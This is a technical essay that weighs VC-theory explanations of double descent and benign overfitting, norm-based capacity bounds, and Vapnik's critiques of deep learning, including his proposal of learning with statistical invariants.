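Most proofs in this area analyse the minimum-norm solution directly, without using uniform convergence. Belkin said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds tight enough to explain interpolation and "no reason they should exist". Zhou and colleagues tested this on their junk-features problem, and their first results agreed with him. Among all weight settings with norm no larger than that of the minimum-norm solution, the worst gap between training and test error grows without limit as the number of examples increases. Considering only the solutions that the algorithm typically returns, as Nagarajan and Kolter did, still leaves a gap of at least three times the noise variance, whereas a proof that the method approaches the lowest possible test error needs a gap equal to the noise variance.

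The outcome changes if the bound has to hold only for models with zero training error. Among all interpolating solutions whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the worst test error approaches α² times the lowest possible error, so a solution with a norm 10% above the minimum has at most 1.21 times that error. This guarantee requires both a small norm and a perfect fit. Learning theorists have used this weaker kind of uniform convergence since the 1980s, and Vapnik's bound also becomes much tighter when training error is zero.

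The approach works only if the constants are exactly right. Zhou and colleagues needed a formula with a leading constant of 1, but the best general result they could cite had a factor of 200,000 (ln n)³, so they obtained the constant by a calculation specific to their problem. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the approach to other norms, with guarantees that depend on effective ranks. Belkin's verdict was too pessimistic, at least for linear regression.

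### The VC explanation of double descent

Lee and Cherkassky make the much bolder claim that classical VC bounds "fully" explain double descent. They thank Vapnik, who is not an author, for "valuable suggestions and insights" on applying the bounds to double descent.

Their argument starts from a formula that caps the VC dimension h of a flat boundary at one plus the smaller of two quantities, the number of features and the squared norm of the weights. With few features, h grows with their number, and the best model balances fit against capacity. Past the threshold, training error stays at zero and the squared norm becomes the smaller quantity. The norm falls as features are added, so a larger model has a smaller VC dimension. Structural risk minimization can order models by number of features or by norm, and on this account double descent appears when a single graph covers both orderings.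 Curth and colleagues later reached a similar diagnosis in a different way.

Lee and Cherkassky add that critics used the wrong bound. In many uniform convergence bounds, the gap between training and test error is of order √(h/n), but in Vapnik's bound for zero training error it is of order h/n, apart from a logarithm. If h/n is 0.1, √(h/n) is about 0.32.

They tested the account on MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8, with 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. The model computed random ReLU features and fitted the output weights either by least squares or as a support vector machine. For least squares, perfect fit came at about 800 features, and beyond that the squared norm and test error fell together. At 2,000 features the squared norm was 3.3 and test error 3.7%. Their version of the bound for zero training error is

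test error ≤ (3h/n) · (ln(n/h) + 1).

The bound gives 8.0% for h = 3.3. Keeping the "+ 1" in the formula for h raises h to 4.3 and the bound to 10.0%. Counting features instead would put h at 2,001 and make the bound vacuous. An estimate that is within a factor of three of the measured error and follows the curve's shape is a real improvement on a vacuous bound.

But it is not the guarantee VC theory provides. Lee and Cherkassky chose the constants because they suited several data sets, and they dropped the confidence term, which would add 1.3 percentage points. With Vapnik's worst-case constants and the confidence term, h = 4.3 gives 16.5%. For clean data they suggest even smaller constants, replacing the 3 with 1, which here would give a "bound" of 2.7% to 3.3%, below the error they measured. They report that these constants underestimate the error when 5% of the labels are wrong.

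The scale of the features is a larger problem. The formula for h assumes that every example lies within a sphere of radius 1. Lee and Cherkassky scale each feature to between −1 and 1 and say that this meets the condition, but an example with N such features can have a length of up to √N, about 45 for 2,000 features. If the examples are shrunk by that factor to fit in the sphere, the weights must be multiplied by 45 to give the same scores, which raises the squared norm from 3.3 to 6,600. The number of features is then smaller than the squared norm, so it limits h instead, and the bound is vacuous. Most examples will be shorter than √N, but the bound falls below 50% only if a typical feature value is no larger than about 0.07.

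The percentages do not hold after this correction, but the qualitative account probably does, because the norm in Belkin and colleagues' illustration already includes the factor √N and still falls from 695 to 159.

The norm, like the margin, is known only after training, while a VC bound needs a set of models fixed in advance. One could list several limits on the norm beforehand and choose among them after training, which would loosen the bound slightly, as in the compression bounds. But the formula counts only labellings that keep every point outside the margin, and new examples can fall inside it.

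### How much the norm explains

*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the VC account. It shows that, for linear and random-feature models, double descent disappears when one plots test error against the norm of the weights. Past the interpolation threshold, test error rises with the norm. However, the norm alone does not determine test error, because a model below the threshold and a model above it can have the same norm, and the larger model then predicts better. VC bounds can allow for some of this difference, since the smaller model also makes training errors.

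Norms are even harder to compare across different features. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm solution on MNIST had a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, which picks out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390, more than tripling its square, but test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. This refutes the simple idea that a smaller norm means a better model. It doesn't cleanly refute the VC formula, which also takes into account the length of the examples, because preprocessing can change that length too.

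Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give a starker example, comparing two polynomials of degree 1,000 that fit the same data perfectly. The first has the smallest weights when written as a sum of powers of x, and the second has the smallest weights when written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard alternative basis. The second predicts tolerably and the first terribly, even though the second has a norm of about two trillion when written in powers of x, a million times that of the first. A small norm helps only if the features suit the problem, and VC theory does not determine which features do.

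Lee and Cherkassky themselves call applying their bounds to deep networks "difficult", because nobody has a formula for the VC dimension of the functions that training can reach. They use the squared norm of the last layer's weights as a stand-in, but only for wide networks and data with little noise. In their single-hidden-layer network with 2,000 units, all trained, that norm was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%, close to the values for random features. They obtained similar curves with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. These results are encouraging, but the data were easy and the analysis rests on the hypothesis that the last layer's norm can stand in for the VC dimension. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) offers a more rigorous version for multilayer networks, which replaces the number of weights with the size of the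 weights along all paths through the network. It covers networks trained with an explicit penalty on that quantity, so it does not explain why unpenalized training works.

Lee and Cherkassky answer that the VC dimension depends on the training algorithm. This is true only if one redefines the set of models as those the algorithm is likely to return. Their explanation then relies on gradient descent returning small weights, a finding that comes from the study of gradient descent and not from VC theory. Belkin and colleagues had already explained the second descent by small norms in 2018. The VC reply adds a plausible link between that explanation and structural risk minimization. It refutes the claim that double descent contradicts VC theory, but saying that VC theory "fully" explains double descent is too strong.

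Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2022), in *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?*, also think that existing theory is enough, but they call theories based on the capacity of a set of models "not adequate". They use algorithmic stability instead, which measures how little a model changes when one training example does. Their version averages over the actual data, so it can differ between true and random labels, unlike the uniform stability that the random-label experiments ruled out. In a toy problem with eight data points and in a random-feature model on 10,000 MNIST digits, Rademacher complexity kept rising as they added parameters, while instability, like test error, rose towards the threshold and then fell. Their experiments cover only shallow models, and measuring stability doesn't explain why the larger model is more stable. But the results count against Lee and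 Cherkassky's claim in one respect, because capacity tracks the second descent only after one restricts the set of models to those with small weights.

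## Vapnik's objections to deep learning, set against the evidence

Vapnik criticized deep learning before Zhang and colleagues published their experiments, for reasons that had little to do with generalization bounds. At a 2015 conference in Berlin, he said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*, he acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems impressively, but said it had the flavour of brute force and was not science. He compared studying machine learning to building a Stradivarius, and solving practical problems to playing the violin, which one can do beautifully without formally understanding it.

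Vapnik later objected more specifically that depth is unnecessary, that deep learning needs far too many examples, that its architectures are guesses, and that its successes do not explain intelligence.

### Memorization and Occam's razor

Vapnik did not mention the random-label experiments in his 2018 and 2020 interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, or in his January 2020 lecture at MIT, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*. When a listener at the lecture asked about overfitting, he answered that it happens because the set of functions is big and there is little data. By that reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network should have overfitted badly on the true labels too.

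Vapnik came closer to the subject in a 2021 paper with Izmailov on support vector machines, *Reinforced SVM method and memorization mechanisms*, which argues that memorizing the training data can improve classification. The argument relies on VC bounds that become tighter as training error falls, like the one used in structural risk minimization. With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 100, for instance, cutting training error from 5% to zero lowers that bound from about 15% to 6.4%, if capacity stays the same. Their method uses a kernel that adds two bell-shaped similarity functions. If one is wide and the other narrow, the wide one produces a smooth rule, and the narrow one can correct the answer at a single training example while hardly changing it elsewhere.

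This clearly departs from the warning Vapnik co-wrote in 1992, but it isn't a reply to Zhang and colleagues. Neither deep networks nor random labels appear in the paper's abstract, and the bounds still require limited capacity, which the Inception network did not have.

Vapnik never held that a good model must be simple. In an interview from before the rise of deep learning, he said that one can generalize while violating Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. His example was a data set about forests, on which 15,000 examples gave 85–87% accuracy and 500,000 gave 98%. He concluded that the good rule was too complicated to describe with a few parameters, and that in such cases one should give up explanation for better prediction. This is consistent with VC theory, since a small set of models has low capacity even if every model in it is complicated. It is harder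 to reconcile with his later objections to deep learning, because deep learning also uses a lot of data to predict well without explaining much.

### Whether depth is necessary

Vapnik's argument against depth rests on the representer theorem, a result about kernel methods. A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. Choosing one determines a large set of functions and a norm for each function, which is small if the function is smooth by that kernel's standard. The theorem concerns the search for the function with the lowest training loss among those whose norm is below some limit. A best function always exists in the form

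f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x),

with one term for each of the n training examples. To see why, split any function in the set into a combination of this form and a remainder perpendicular to all n terms. The remainder is zero at every training example, so it adds to the norm without improving the fit, and one can drop it.

The formula describes a network with a single hidden layer. Vapnik (2020) therefore writes in the slides for *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* that the optimal solution belongs to a one-layer network, not a multi-layer one. He had gone further on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, saying "you don't need deep learning".

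That does not follow, because the solution is optimal only for the chosen kernel. The theorem applies equally to a kernel that compares raw pixels and to one that compares the outputs of a hundred-layer network, in which case only the last step is shallow. It gives no reason to prefer either kernel.

The choice matters a great deal in practice. Zhang and colleagues' unregularized kernel methods had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, so that task hardly needs depth. On CIFAR-10, a standard kernel applied to the pixels had a test error of 46%. Preprocessing the images with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, lowered the error to 17%, and regularization lowered it further to 15%. The network's 32,000 filters were all random. For comparison, the Inception network's error was 14.25% without augmentation or weight decay.

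These figures partly support Vapnik. Most of the improvement came from convolution with untrained filters, and a shallow method on top of them came within three percentage points of a deep network. Without convolution, adding layers helped little. A plain network had an error of 47.6% with three hidden layers and 49.5% with one, and neither version beat the kernel on raw pixels. But this Inception was a small network from 2016, and later deep networks have reached much lower error on CIFAR-10.

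Learned features can also have an advantage that no choice of kernel removes. Suppose each input is a list of 100 coin tosses, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, which the learner has to identify. There are 161,700 possible triples, and their products are all uncorrelated. A kernel method with n examples can only combine n functions that depend on the inputs and not on the labels. These can account for at most n/161,700 of the variance of the label, averaged over the triples. To account for half of it, any kernel method needs more than 80,000 examples. A learner that checked each triple against the labels would need only about 30, because the product of a wrong triple differs from the label in about half the examples.

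A neural network doesn't check triples one by one, and gradient descent may fail to find the right features. But theorists have since proved that a network trained with gradient descent can learn some functions of this general type from far fewer examples than any kernel method needs. The representer theorem can't establish that depth is unnecessary in general, though depth may be unnecessary for recognizing digits.

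### Predicates and the MNIST challenge

Deep networks reach about 0.5% test error on MNIST with 60,000 training examples, a number Vapnik called "unacceptable" in his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2020. His alternative is learning with statistical invariants, which Vapnik and Izmailov describe in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory* (2019) as learning driven by both data and invariants.

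Vapnik explains the idea with the proverb that an animal which looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The proverb needs only three properties, not thousands of labelled birds. He calls such a property a predicate. Formally, it is any function φ that assigns a number to each input, such as the degree of symmetry of an image. The matching invariant is the condition

φ(x₁)f(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)f(xₙ) = φ(x₁)y₁ + … + φ(xₙ)yₙ,

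where f(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that x belongs to the class, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the class is the digit 3, φ measures the symmetry between the top and bottom halves, and the training set contains four 3s with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The right-hand side is then 3.6. If a model instead picks out four lopsided 5s that each score 0.3, the left-hand side is 1.2, so the invariant excludes that model.

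Each new invariant shrinks the set of admissible models, which can lower the set's capacity, whereas adding features tends to raise it. Vapnik argues that one labelled example carries at most one bit of information, enough to discard half of the remaining models, while a good predicate can discard many more. A predicate can also be legitimate but useless, such as "plays chess like a duck". Vapnik regards choosing good predicates as the essence of intelligence and says he doesn't know how people do it.

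Predicates have a statistical advantage too. If one chooses a predicate before seeing the data, the ordinary law of large numbers brings its sample average close to its true average, with no need for uniform convergence. This advantage weakens if one uses the data to find the predicate, as Vapnik did with records of diabetes patients. He looked for a region where the model's predictions contradicted the labels and added a predicate for that region, and the error fell from 22.73% to 22.07%.

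He also told his MIT audience that more predicates mean less overfitting, and that infinitely many would leave only one function. That is true if one knows the averages exactly. But if one computes them from n examples, n independent predicates give n equations whose only solution is f(x) = y at every training example. The model then interpolates the training data, including any wrong labels, and the equations don't determine its values at other points. The method therefore depends on having a few good predicates rather than many.

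Vapnik's slides report encouraging results on small data sets. He combined invariants with a new loss function that takes account of where the training points lie, and error on four data sets was 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points lower than with a support vector machine. On the diabetes data set, his method had an error of 24.56% with 151 examples, while the support vector machine had 25.43% with 612. On the MAGIC data set, his method had an error of 17.35% with 242 examples, while the support vector machine had 18.03% with 1,903. His method therefore used about a quarter of the data in the first case and an eighth in the second. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the invariants from that of the new loss function, and they don't include deep networks.

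He ended the lecture with a challenge to find predicates that give about 0.5% error on MNIST with only 600 training examples, 60 per digit. When he added invariants to a deep network trained on 1,000 examples, the best set, 16 predicates that measure how strongly an image matches simple wave patterns, lowered its error from 3.4% to 2.8%. That is still more than five times the target error, even with more training examples than the challenge allows. In the 2020 interview he said he thought he knew invariants that would meet the challenge, but he did not name them, and he wanted universal ones that would also work for other images.

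### Knowledge from outside the training set

Deep learning already uses some knowledge of the kind Vapnik has in mind. In data augmentation, practitioners add altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or brightened ones, with the same labels, so the network learns that these changes don't change the label. On ImageNet, augmentation alone raised Zhang and colleagues' test accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95%, while weight decay alone raised it to 67.18%.

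Vapnik used the same idea in his lecture when he showed rotated, stretched and thickened copies of a digit and said that with such transformations one does not need much data. He also counts convolution as a predicate, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, but he thought that nothing as clear had been added to deep networks since. These results support his claim that prior knowledge can replace examples, and they also show that deep learning relies less on brute force than he suggests.

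The large pretrained models of 2025 and 2026 further complicate his complaint. After training on vast collections of text and images, they can often perform a new task from a few examples, or from a description in words alone. Vapnik's own picture of good teaching is similar. He discussed a piano teacher who tells a student to play like a butterfly, and considered the remark a predicate that immediately affects the playing.

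Such models can meet his demand for a hundredfold saving if one counts only examples of the new task, but their full training data is far larger than that of the networks he criticized. People also bring earlier experience to a new task. When Fridman said that he had needed years of childhood to learn to tell a 2 from a 3, Vapnik agreed that "you must know something more than digits". Pretraining is one way to acquire that knowledge, although it doesn't produce the short list of predicates he wants. MNIST would be a poor test of these models because their training data very probably included handwritten digits.

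### Architectures as guesses

Choosing a network's architecture means choosing a set of functions, and Vapnik said in 2018 that designers have no grounds for calling their choice good: "it's your fantasy". He faults learning theory too. Vapnik (2019), in an article also called *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, distinguishes selecting a suitable set of functions from finding the best function in it. Textbooks treat only the second problem and take the set as given, which he called "science about nothing".

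Sterkenburg and colleagues identify a related gap in current explanations of deep learning. Many of these explanations have three steps: training prefers some perfectly fitting models to others, the preferred models are simple, and simple models predict well. They object to the third step. A theorem in VC theory connects the low capacity of a set of models to a small generalization gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, such as a small norm or a short description, which the newer explanations rely on. This kind of simplicity also depends on the notation, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They argue that describing the preferred models as simple disguises a substantial assumption about the data as a familiar principle of method.

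The objection is strong against explanations that rely on smoothness or a small norm, but weaker against compression bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error for an individual model if the coding scheme is fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. But VC theory needs a similar assumption to get low test error, because a set of models with low capacity may contain no good one. Both theories limit the gap without the assumption.

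Their argument supports Vapnik only insofar as nobody has derived the inductive biases of deep networks from general principles. It does not show that those biases are bad, and it applies equally to his own method, since no theorem shows that symmetry is a good predicate for digits or that a particular kernel suits photographs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues leave open how to close the gap. They find it hard to believe that the world is simple in general, but people may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Researchers could also look for assumptions that hold only in some fields. Photographs, for example, have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks may be well suited to exploit, while one study they cite found that the same preference for simplicity works less well on tables of data. This last approach seems the most promising because researchers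 can test it one field at a time, and it would give designers the kind of reasons that Vapnik says they lack.

### Success and intelligence

In the 2018 interview, Fridman asked about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Vapnik replied that this showed Go was "not a very difficult problem". If he explained every success of deep learning this way, none could count as evidence against his view.

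The reply that the problem was easy is much less plausible if a neural network helps to prove a theorem that generations of mathematicians have worked on.

Vapnik's main claim, however, is that building systems that imitate people does not explain what intelligence is. In 2020 he called engineers' achievements great and said he expected more. A proof found with a neural network is compatible with his claim, because people can check every line of it without knowing how the network found it. To refute him, researchers would have to work out how trained networks solve problems and explain it in terms general enough to use elsewhere.

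Vapnik also made a claim that is easier to test. In 2020 he said he did not think machines could find good predicates, and that matching the MNIST record with a hundredth of the examples would require intelligence. By his own standard, it would count against his claim if a system came up with a few general predicates by itself, used them to match the record with that few examples, and then used them on other kinds of images.

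Generalization bounds cannot settle either claim, because they only limit how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training data, when both come from the same source. A guarantee of 1% error for a network trained on 60,000 digits would not show whether 600 would have been enough with better predicates, or whether the network uses anything like the idea of symmetry. A network with a vacuous bound might still use that idea.
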